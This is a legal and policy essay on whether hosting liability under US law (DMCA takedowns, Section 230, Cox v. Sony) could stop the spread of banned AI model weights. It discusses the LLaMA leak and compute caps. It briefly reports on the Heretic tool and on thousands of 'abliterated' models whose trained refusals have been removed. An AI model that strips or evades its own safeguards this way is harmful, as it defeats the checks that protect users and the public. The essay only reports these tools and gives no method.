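# Hosting liability as a means of stopping the distribution of banned AI model weights

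## How model weights reach users and what the law can ask of the companies in between

Hosting liability is a company's legal responsibility for files it stores for other people. Courts and regulators have long applied it to pirated music and images of child abuse, but applying it to AI models would be newer. If governments banned certain models, copies of some would already be on public websites. One way to slow further copying would be to make the companies that store and deliver the files liable for them. Whether that could work depends partly on how the files travel and what the law can require of each company along the way.

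### The file

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers. The developer adjusts these numbers through a huge amount of computation, called training, until the model gives useful output. The finished numbers are the model weights, also called parameters. Anyone with the weights can run the model using a small amount of code and suitable chips.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open" means less here than it does for ordinary software. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This omission hardly matters to a host, since people come for the weights alone.

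Model weight files are large by household standards but manageable. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes (trillion bytes), according to Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second and fits on one external hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the top open models at around 1 terabyte.

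Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and then run on a cluster of only a few. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company offers a compressed version of its largest model that runs on four chips. Anyone who obtains the file therefore has the result of the training run without having paid for it.

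### From developer to user

The usual route to users starts at a model hub, a host built for sharing AI models. The biggest is Hugging Face, which *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, describes as "the primary destination for open models". Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024). A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 in February 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported more than 3 million at the start of December in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*.

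According to Hugging Face's summer report, as summarized by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 1.5% of the model repositories on the site account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those above 100 billion parameters account for about 1% of downloads. A ban confined to the largest models would therefore remove few of the site's downloads, though it might affect the site's reputation among developers.

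A typical download passes through several companies. The developer uploads the weights to the hub, which may keep them on storage rented from a cloud company. When a user requests the file, a delivery network may send it from a temporary copy on a nearby server, and the user's access provider (the company that sells the internet connection) delivers it to the user. A search engine may have led the user to the page. The developer can also use a code-sharing site such as GitHub instead of the hub, or put the file in a cloud storage account and publish the link.

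In peer-to-peer sharing, users' computers send a file directly to one another, and no central server hosts it. Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 list of model hubs had one entry, Shoggoth, that worked this way.

Lawyers call all the companies in this chain intermediaries, because they store, deliver or link to material that others supply. US copyright law sorts them by what they do with the file. Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects each kind of intermediary from copyright claims on different conditions:

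| Link in the chain | What it does with the file | What it must do after a valid notice to keep its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub or cloud storage | Stores it for a user | Remove it, or cut off access, "expeditiously" |
| Delivery network | Keeps a temporary copy | Remove the copy, but only once the original is down or a court has ordered it down |
| Access provider | Carries it in transit | Nothing about the single file, though it needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers |
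| Search engine | Links to it | Remove the link |
| Peer-to-peer network | Users store and send it themselves | There is no host to notify |

Under this scheme, at least, the delivery network doesn't have to act until the host does, so stopping distribution depends almost entirely on whether the host takes down the original copy.

### Storing the file and selling its use

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. Companies load the weights onto their own chips and charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August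 2026 were open-weight.

Companies that sell use of a model differ legally from hubs because they keep the weights for their own business, while the copyright protection for hosts covers storage "at the direction of a user". A hosting duty, meaning a legal duty not to store or deliver banned weights, backed by a penalty, would reach these sellers if it covered storage of any kind, but not if it covered only storage for users. The same company can be in both positions. Hugging Face, for example, hosts files and also rents out machines to run them.

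Developers already use contracts to control the companies that sell access to their models. If a company sells access to models and its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, Kimi K3's license requires it to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

### One file under four legal treatments

Suppose a user trains a banned model a little further and uploads the result to a hub under a new name. The new model is a derivative, meaning it was made by changing another model's weights. Nobody at the hub looks at it. Three days later, a government agency writes to the hub, identifies the file and demands its removal. The hub's obligations then depend on which of four treatments the law applies.

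Under **immunity**, the hub isn't liable for users' material, even if it knows what the material is, and it doesn't have to do anything about it. The best-known example is Section 230 in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, under which no online service is treated as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else supplies. The hub may still delete the file, and Section 230 also protects it when it removes, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright. ARTICLE 19, an organization that campaigns for free expression, prefers near-absolute immunity to the alternatives, partly because companies under takedown systems remove material before any court has decided that it is illegal.

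A **safe harbor** protects the hub only while it meets certain conditions. The hub is protected for the first three days because it neither knows about the file nor has obvious signs of it in view. In copyright cases, courts have put the burden of looking for infringements on the copyright holders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. The agency's letter gives the hub that knowledge, so the hub must then remove the file promptly or lose its protection. If the copyright procedure applied, the hub would also tell the uploader, who could object under penalty of perjury. The file would then go back up within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant went to court. Ignoring the letter would not itself be an offense, and somebody would still have to sue the hub and win on other grounds.

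A **duty to act on notice** closes that gap. *Notice and Fair Balance*, by Angelopoulos and Smet, describes how the takedown systems of the 1990s have turned into a range of "notice-and-action" rules that vary by country. The EU's Digital Services Act combines two of the treatments: its first article provides for both a "conditional exemption from liability" and separate duties of diligence (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*). Where a duty of this sort applies, the hub must have a channel for the agency's letter, decide what to do about the file, and reply. It may conclude that the file is lawful and keep it at its own risk, but a regulator can penalize it for not replying even if no lawsuit over the file would succeed.

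Under **strict liability**, the hub is in breach from the moment the file goes up, even if it has received no letter and doesn't know what the file is. ARTICLE 19 gives the example of China, where intermediaries must actively monitor content or face sanctions. The hub's only protection is to check each file before publishing it. Hugging Face gained about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网, or about 6,600 a day. No staff could study that many, so a hub like this would have to automate the check or stop taking uploads from strangers.

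### Why a safe harbor needs a liability behind it

The safe harbor is the easiest of the four to overrate. Let *L* be what a host expects to lose in court by leaving a file up, and *c* the cost of taking it down, including staff time and annoyed users. A host that cares only about money will remove the file when *L* is greater than *c*. The safe harbor makes removal worthwhile by reducing *L* to zero for hosts that comply. But if no law prohibits storing the file, *L* is already zero and the host gains nothing by complying.

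The US Supreme Court came close to producing this situation in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet access provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court threw out the verdict. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that knowing what customers are doing is no longer enough for this type of liability. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

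Sony objected that the safe harbors would then have no effect. The Court replied that the statute "merely creates new defenses from liability", a passage Morrison Foerster quotes in *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought access providers now had little reason to keep complying. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make online platforms harder to sue as well. But Cox only carried traffic, and how far the decision helps a company that stores the file on its own disks is a separate question.

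A legislature that only copied the takedown procedure for banned weights would therefore change very little. It would first have to make storing or delivering the weights unlawful, and then decide how far to excuse hosts that did not know they were doing so. The United States has not taken the first step. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

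### Content inside a model, and the model as a tool

Under existing law, a hosted file can be illegal either because of what it contains or because of what people do with it. Gorwa and Veale show that a model fits neither category well.

Models contain content, in a sense. Researchers can give a language model the opening of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. GPT-J, an early open model, had memorized at least 1% of its training data by that test. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt brings out a memorized text, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the text. They describe a harder case, semantic reconstruction, in which the output matches nothing in the training data exactly, such as a cloned voice speaking words its owner never recorded or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. British law on child abuse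 images already extends to data "capable of conversion" into a fake photograph, and they think some image models would fall under it. A model hub usually cannot see the training data, so it may find out what a model contains only after people have started using it.

Model weights are also a general tool. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, and one user protested that "a model is a tool". A moderator who takes that view seriously can judge a model by its developer's stated purpose, by actual misuse, or by what it could be made to do. Gorwa and Veale match these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Reading a stated purpose takes little effort, but working out what a model could do takes testing and foresight that few hubs have the resources for. American copyright law has been lenient toward general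 tools since 1984, when the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable because the machine had substantial lawful uses, as general-purpose models also do.

A ban on particular weights would avoid this argument. The file would be illegal because of which model it is, so the hub would not have to judge its contents or anyone's intentions. But the hub would have to recognize the file and its derivatives, and popular models have many. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to 凤凰网.

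### When a compute cap reaches models already released

The ban would probably be a compute cap, a limit on the computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Barnett describes such a regime, taken from a draft international agreement. States would forbid training above the cap, but people could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Hosts would have no model weights to remove as long as that assumption holds.

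Governments could set the cap on training computation below some released models from the start, or lower it later. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and accepts that the cap would have to come down if dangerous models became trainable beneath it. If a released model took a tenth of the computation first allowed, a cap that fell threefold a year would drop below it in about two years, and one that fell sixtyfold a year would do so in about seven months. Because older models used computation less efficiently, a cap lowered to keep up with new methods could ban a model that was no more dangerous than when it was released. A treaty would have to specify whether the lower cap applied to old weights.

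Once dangerous weights have been released, recovering every copy is unrealistic. Barnett classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse and concludes that governments should prevent the training instead. His argument is persuasive if the goal is that nobody has the file. Hosting liability has the narrower aim of stopping downloads by people who do not yet have a copy. Most such downloads go through a single company, which Gorwa and Veale call a potential "chokepoint". It is uncertain whether the threat of liability would make that company refuse to host the file, and whether the cloud providers and delivery networks that could replace it would also refuse.

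## Using the US copyright takedown procedure against model weights

American hosts already have a procedure for removing users' files on request. It comes from section 512 of the copyright statute, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added in 1998, and hosts follow it to keep the safe harbor described above. Meta has used it against copies of one of its own AI models. The procedure exists for copyright owners, and it does not take into account how dangerous a file is. A government that had banned a model might hope to use it anyway, because it is fast and leaves the host few judgments to make.

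### What a host must do to stay protected

Under section 512 of govinfo's *Title 17*, a company must qualify separately for each of four classes of service (transit, temporary copies, storage and links). A cloud company that stores a model's weights and also runs a delivery network must therefore meet two sets of conditions for the same file.

A host must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices. It must also adopt and apply a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It loses protection if it profits directly from an infringement it has the right and ability to control. Read literally, that last condition would disqualify every host, because every host can delete files. Ochoa (2026), a law professor, explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that courts have avoided this result by requiring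 "something more" than the power to remove a file.

Section 512 doesn't make a host's protection depend on monitoring, so copyright owners have to look for infringements themselves. If somebody uploads the same weights again under another name, section 512 doesn't require the model hub to compare the new file with the one it removed. The copyright owner has to find the new copy and send another notice.

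### From notice to restoration

A valid notice is a signed, written message to the host's agent. The sender must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing file, give enough information for the host to find the file, and include contact details. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorized. Only the sender's claim to be the owner or to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. A sender can be sued for damages for knowingly misrepresenting that a file infringes, but not for an honest mistake.

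Locating the infringing copies is the laborious part of a notice. An owner can list several works in one notice, but the host still needs to be able to find each infringing copy, which often means a specific web address for each, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. For a model with as many derivatives as Qwen, the list of addresses would be very long.

An uploader who objects to the removal has to send the hub a counter-notice with their name, address, telephone number and consent to be sued in a US federal court. The file returns 10 to 14 business days after the hub receives the counter-notice.

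So an uploader who objects can force the owner to go to court within about three weeks or see the file return. An anonymous uploader, however, must give up anonymity to object. Without first filing a lawsuit, the owner can also ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that makes the host identify the uploader.

The U.S. Copyright Office says an owner can send a takedown notice without registering the copyright, but must register a US work before suing over it. A developer that had never tried to register its weights would therefore have to do so before going to court, and explain what in them is a work of authorship.

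### Why a government cannot send the notice

Only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorized, can send a notice under section 512. An agency that wrote to a hub about a banned model would be neither, so the hub could leave the file up without losing any protection against copyright claims, which are the only claims the section covers.

According to the Copyright Office's guidance, a person in a photograph that somebody else took usually can't use the procedure to remove it, even if the picture is intimate and its publication does serious harm. That person has to rely on privacy law or the website's own rules. People endangered by an AI model are in much the same position, because being harmed by a file doesn't give anyone copyright in it.

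A developer could authorize an agency to send notices on its behalf. That might work for a company that regretted a release or whose weights had been stolen. It would be less useful with a developer who had published the weights and wanted people to keep using them, particularly one outside the country that imposed the ban. Hosts also separate copyright from other complaints. In its *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, GitHub tells people not to use the process for trademark disputes or sensitive data, which have their own procedures.

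### What an open license leaves to claim

Even a cooperative developer may have given up its right to stop others from copying its weights. Many developers release weights under permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0, which let anybody copy, change and redistribute the files. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can't withdraw this permission later. Its example is WizardLM 2, which Microsoft released on Hugging Face under an Apache license and promptly deleted because the company had skipped its toxicity tests. By then people had downloaded the model and shared it again, as the license allowed.

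Gagnon and colleagues propose a new type of license that a developer could tighten or revoke if serious problems came to light. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and allow time to comply, and anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the revocation too. This would give a later takedown notice a legal basis. But the license would not apply to models already released under ordinary open licenses, and developers would have to choose to use it.

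More restrictive licenses give developers more grounds for a claim. The Llama 4 license, quoted in a forum discussion titled *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, grants only a "limited license". It gives individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The license text collected by ScanCode LicenseDB also prohibits uses such as spam and impersonation. Meta could argue that somebody who breaks these terms is copying the weights without permission.

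In September 2026, Meta released a model called Muse Glimmer under the more permissive Apache 2.0 license, which Willison (2026) welcomed as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The change is good for users, but it leaves Meta with almost no basis for a takedown if it later wants the model removed.

### Whether weights are protected by copyright

All of this assumes that copyright protects model weights, which lawyers dispute. US copyright law protects original expression by a human author and excludes facts, methods and systems. An automatic process sets the weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and no engineer chooses any particular number for its expressive effect. The weights are also functional, in that people want them for what they make a computer do.

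The argument against copyright protection looks stronger, at least for weights that come straight out of an automated training run. A developer could argue that its staff chose the training data, the network design and the order of training, and that copyright protects software even though software is functional. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because a programmer decides what each line of a program says, whereas the people who train a model set up the conditions and accept the resulting numbers.

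The takedown procedure can work for a long time without anybody settling whether the copyright claim is valid. GitHub says it checks that a notice meets the minimum legal requirements and leaves the merits to the two sides. It does have technical and legal experts review complaints that a program breaks copy protection, and it leaves the program up if they can't tell whether the complaint is valid. Ordinary copyright notices get no such review, so a developer with a doubtful claim to its weights can have them removed as long as no uploader is willing to object under a real name.

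Relying on a copyright claim over the weights is convenient for the developer but a poor foundation for a ban, because the claim would be most likely to be challenged when the stakes were highest. If a court then held that copyright doesn't protect weights, every later takedown notice for any model's weights would lack a legal basis.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, giving the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent, a form of peer-to-peer sharing, and copies began to appear elsewhere. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies from its site. On March 20 a contractor, OpSec Online, wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf.

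GitHub published the short notice, as it does with all such notices. Meta (2023) identified its work by the model's name and a link to a blog post, and gave one infringing address, a repository called llama-dl, which was a tool for downloading weights stored elsewhere. Meta complained of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property, so the wording covered a download tool as well as a copy. Meta did not explain in the notice why the weights were a copyrighted work.

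GitHub took down 403 repositories. Most were forks, which are copies of a project that other users make in their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks up when it disables the original, because their owners may have changed them or may have a right to use the material. But the repositories in a network of more than 100 would be hard to review one by one, so GitHub may disable the whole network if the sender of the takedown notice declares, after looking at a representative number of forks, that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. Meta included that declaration in its notice almost word for word.

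GitHub removed hundreds of copies in response to one letter listing one address, and this is the most useful detail in the episode for somebody designing a ban. GitHub did not have to investigate the forks itself, because its system records which repositories are forks of which. A copy that a user had downloaded and uploaded again as a new project would not have appeared in those records, and Meta would have had to find it separately.

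The torrent stayed available because it had no host for Meta to notify, and takedowns couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. The episode doesn't show how many people the notices kept from getting the model, partly because Meta soon loosened its restrictions, releasing the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download in July 2023.

### The Heretic notice

In May 2026 a firm representing Meta emailed a legal notice about derivatives of Llama to the Heretic Free Software Project, which makes a tool that removes a language model's trained refusals of certain requests. The project took the derivatives down from all the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

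Meta sent its notice to the Heretic project itself, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, so the files came down without any decision by a host. It is also unclear what law Meta relied on. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the claims were not fully public and suggests that the likely basis was the Llama license. If so, Meta could act because its license was restrictive, and it would have had much weaker grounds to object to a derivative of an Apache-licensed model.

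Complying seems to have done the project little harm. According to AI-RADAR, the project remarked sarcastically that 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on a popular leaderboard. The project also set up a mirror on Codeberg, a code-sharing site in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider.

Other models with their safeguards removed were still easy to find. In July, two months after the notice, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, "abliterated" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Meta had no claim over those derived from other companies' models. A ban on a dangerous modification would need to cover it whichever company had trained the original model, but each company can use copyright only against models derived from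 its own.

### Books and songs inside the weights

Someone other than the developer might own a copyright in part of the file. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting a model that has memorized a novel is much like hosting a copy of the book. If they are right, the novelist could request its removal. The developer's license wouldn't prevent this, because the developer can't give away rights in someone else's novel.

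A novelist who wanted a model taken down would have to send the site hosting it a notice identifying the novel and the model. At this stage, Section 512 requires only a good faith belief that the novel was infringed, though a careful author would first test whether the model could reproduce the text. The site can't remove one novel from the weights, so it would have to remove the entire model or refuse the notice. If the uploader objected, a court would have to decide whether weights that can produce a text are a copy of it.

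US litigation over training data has so far offered a narrower route. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors complained that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a training dataset that they said contained pirated books. A federal judge in California let the claim proceed in May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). The claim targeted only the scripts, not NVIDIA's wider software for building models, and the judge found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. Weights are harder to attack this way because a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. An author would do better to argue that the weights themselves are a copy of the book.

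Even if that argument succeeded, it would be a poor way to enforce a ban. Large language models are trained on similar text, so a rule that weights are unlawful if they contain memorized books could apply to permitted models as easily as banned ones. Authors would decide which models to pursue, and might drop their claims in exchange for payment. A developer could also train a model to stop reciting books without removing its dangerous abilities.

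### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

The Supreme Court's decision of March 25, 2026 in favor of the access provider Cox weakened hosts' legal reason to answer notices.

The music companies had considerable evidence that Cox knew its customers were infringing copyright. Over two years Cox received notice of 163,148 infringements, and it gave subscribers 13 warnings before it would consider closing an account, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*. It closed 32 accounts for infringement and, Ochoa notes, hundreds of thousands for nonpayment over the same period. A jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

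For half a century, lower courts had held a company liable for contributing to infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially helped. The Supreme Court replaced this with a test of intent. A company is now liable for contributing only if it encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its service as a way to get free music, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

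The Court treated the safe harbors only as defenses, citing a provision in section 512 under which a company's failure to qualify for protection doesn't count against its other defenses. A host can therefore ignore every notice, lose the safe harbor, and still win because it never infringed.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that the majority had consigned the safe harbor "to obsolescence". She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which ordinarily applies to people who deliberately help someone else do wrong. Cox would still not have been liable under her approach, because it couldn't tell who was using a connection. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that somebody there was likely to infringe again, but the infringer could be any member of the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

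A model hub that has received a precise notice knows which file the complaint is about and which account uploaded it, and it can remove the file without cutting off a household's internet access. A hub that kept the file up might well be liable under Sotomayor's test, but this knowledge isn't enough under the majority's. Before *Cox*, the lower courts that cover much of the technology industry had held hosts liable if they knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it. Cooley reads *Cox* as rejecting theories that go beyond the Court's two routes to liability.

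### Why a host might still obey a notice

*Cox* concerned liability for other people's infringements. A host may also infringe directly, because it stores the copy on its own machines and sends it to anyone who requests it. Ochoa expects hosts to keep following the takedown procedure mainly because of this risk. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so the Court's new test does not protect hosts from liability for it, but the safe harbor does.

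Copyright owners usually have to show a deliberate act by the host, beyond running a system that automatically stores what users upload. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California found such an act in a case brought by the photographer Michael Grecco, who alleged that Twitter had ignored takedown notices for 111 of his photographs. The judge held that leaving the pictures up after receiving the notices was Twitter's own conduct, and allowed the claim for direct infringement to proceed.

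Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, thinks the judge got this wrong and an appeal court could reverse every part of the decision. The judge treated the case as different from *Cox* because Twitter had taken no action, but barely explained why that should matter under a test of intent. In June another federal judge in California rejected a similar argument against YouTube. Both decisions are from trial courts, so a host that ignores a precise notice can't know which view will prevail.

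The notice needs to be precise. In 2025 a judge in the same district as the Twitter case found Grecco's claims against TikTok inadequate because Grecco hadn't said when he sent his notices or how they identified the photographs.

Hosts can also be vicariously liable if they profit directly from an infringement and fail to use their power to stop it. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling. A website that earns money from visitors may be easier to hold liable if infringing files attract them. Justin Hughes, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), would still advise such sites to be careful. If a hub lets people download weights for free, the copyright owner would have to show how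 the particular file made the hub money.

Most hosts will probably keep complying with takedown notices. Perkins Coie, a law firm, predicts in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most providers will want the additional layer of protection that complying gives them. They have already built the procedure, and removing a file takes little work. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government also mentioned reputation and business relationships with content companies as reasons to comply.

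A hub risks less money by hosting a single infringing model than by hosting many infringing songs or books. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service. The award depends on the number of works, not the number of downloads. If a developer sued a hub over one model, and the court treated the weights as one work, it could award at most $150,000 on this scale. The developer could claim its actual losses instead, but these would be hard to show for weights it had given away.

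Copyright owners whose books a model had memorized could threaten to claim far more. If a court accepted that the model contained copies of 10,000 registered books, damages on the same scale would run from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. A hub might then remove the model quickly, but its reason would be the books, and copyright owners could make the same threat against many models that no government had banned.

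Even a large judgment can't stop some hosts. In November 2025 the television company DISH won $41.85 million from Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had once advertised its services as "DMCA Ignored" and, according to DISH, had ignored more than 500 notices. Virtual Systems didn't defend the original case. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company later asked the court to reconsider in light of *Cox*, and the judge refused. Virtual Systems' website still tells customers that Ukraine is "much more tolerant to copyright breaches".

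One answer to such hosts is to block them. Section 512 already provides for court orders requiring an access provider to block a specific foreign site. But after *Cox* it is doubtful whether a provider that merely carries the traffic infringes at all, and without an infringement a court may have no basis for the order. Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills that would let courts order the blocking of foreign piracy and criminal sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. A foreign hub that hosted a banned model with its developer's permission would not be a piracy site, so Congress would have to write the ban on weights into the law separately.

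## Section 230, the First Amendment and a US law against hosting

Section 230 protects hosts from many lawsuits, but not from copyright claims. A ban on particular weights would lack that exception unless Congress amended Section 230. Neither a statute nor a treaty can override the First Amendment, which limits the power of the federal government and the states to stop people from publishing.

### A hospital sues a model hub

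Suppose somebody downloads a model from a hub and uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. Nobody can find the attacker, so the hospital sues the hub for negligence, arguing that the hub had received warnings about the model and should have taken it down.

Courts in California and other western states would apply the test in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region. Under that test, the hub wins if it provides an "interactive computer service", the hospital's claim treats the hub as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information.

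A model hub easily counts as such a service, because the definition includes anything that "enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Judges decide whether a claim treats the hub as a publisher by looking at the duty the hub allegedly broke, whatever the hospital calls its claim. Publishing includes deciding whether to withdraw other people's material, and the hospital is complaining that the hub didn't withdraw a file.

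The hospital would get little help from recent cases. Two Rohingya women sued Meta for at least $150 billion over Facebook posts that they said had incited attacks on their villages in Myanmar. Among other things, they blamed Meta for employing too few competent moderators. The Ninth Circuit threw the case out in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) and held that asking a platform to monitor and review users' material "goes to Section 230's core".

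The remaining issue is the source of the information, which the statute defines as whoever is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing it. Here that is the developer and perhaps the uploader, but not the hub, which only stored the file. The hospital will therefore probably lose unless it can show that weights aren't information or that its claim isn't about publishing.

### Whether weights are "information"

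PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* summarizes Section 230's definitions, which cover the internet, the services that the section protects and the people who create content, but not the word "information".

The hub would argue that weights are information in the ordinary sense of the word. They record what a training run extracted from its data, and they do nothing until somebody loads them into a computer. A company that publishes files for printing guns made the same argument in court, calling its files "mere information stores". Few judges would want to rule that files that make computers do things fall outside Section 230, because every code-sharing site would then lose its protection for most of what its users upload.

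The hospital would reply that nobody reads weights, and that it was harmed because somebody ran the file, which communicated nothing to anyone. Judges have distinguished tools from texts before. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit compared an aeronautical chart to a compass and treated it as a product, but regarded a book about mushrooms as "pure thought and expression". Congress also passed Section 230 in 1996 to address a narrower problem, which was that courts had begun to hold online services liable for messages that users posted on their boards.

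The hub has the better argument, at least when people download the file and run it themselves, because "information" is a broad word and the chart case wasn't about Section 230. But the hub's position is weaker if it runs the model on its own machines. A company loses the immunity for content if it made a "material contribution" to it, and the hospital could argue that a company selling use of the model had helped write the malicious software. The same argument might apply to a hub that compressed the weights itself and offered the smaller version for download.

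### Claims about a dangerous product

The hospital could also try to describe the hub as the supplier of a dangerous product. This approach worked in *Lemmon*, where the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap from a negligent design suit by the parents of two crash victims. Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displays a user's speed on a photo. Many users believed the app would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour.

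The judges reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that Snap could have met it without changing anything its users posted. But they said the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the men other users' photos of fast driving, because that would have treated Snap as a publisher.

Snap could have changed its own filter, but a hub can't make somebody else's model safer. It can only remove the model or restrict access to it, and those are a publisher's decisions. *Lemmon* would fit better if the hub had built the dangerous feature itself, such as a button that strips out a model's refusals. *Lemmon* also fits the developer, who designed the model and has no immunity for its own work.

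The Rohingya plaintiffs also described their case as one about product design. They said that Facebook's system of likes and shares encouraged extreme posts and that its algorithm spread them, but the judges held that matching users with content is publishing. In an earlier case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim about a platform's system for reporting harmful material, and the Rohingya plaintiffs lost that argument only because they barely raised it. A hub that gave people no way to report a dangerous model might therefore be liable for that omission, though not for the model itself.

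This line of cases may not last. All three judges in the Rohingya case wrote or joined separate opinions complaining that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

The Third Circuit has already gone further. *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had put on her feed without her searching for it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230, which covers only other people's speech, didn't apply. It admitted that the holding might conflict with earlier decisions, including one of its own. In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, Goldman complained that holding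 the wrong party liable doesn't serve justice.

The ruling threatens model hubs less than that title might suggest. The judges said that TikTok might have looked more like a "repository" than a promoter if the girl had found the video by searching. People often come to a model hub for a particular model, and a hub that returns search results is much closer to a repository. Publishing a list of staff recommendations would be riskier. The judges didn't decide what happens when an algorithm responds only to users' behavior, as a chart of the most downloaded models does.

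A separate opinion by Judge Matey would matter more to a hosting duty. Matey reads Section 230 as protecting a company for hosting what users upload, but not for continuing to distribute material it knows is harmful. On that reading, the hospital might win if the hub had ignored a specific warning. But Matey wrote only for himself, and most courts have held that a company keeps its immunity even after it learns that the material is harmful.

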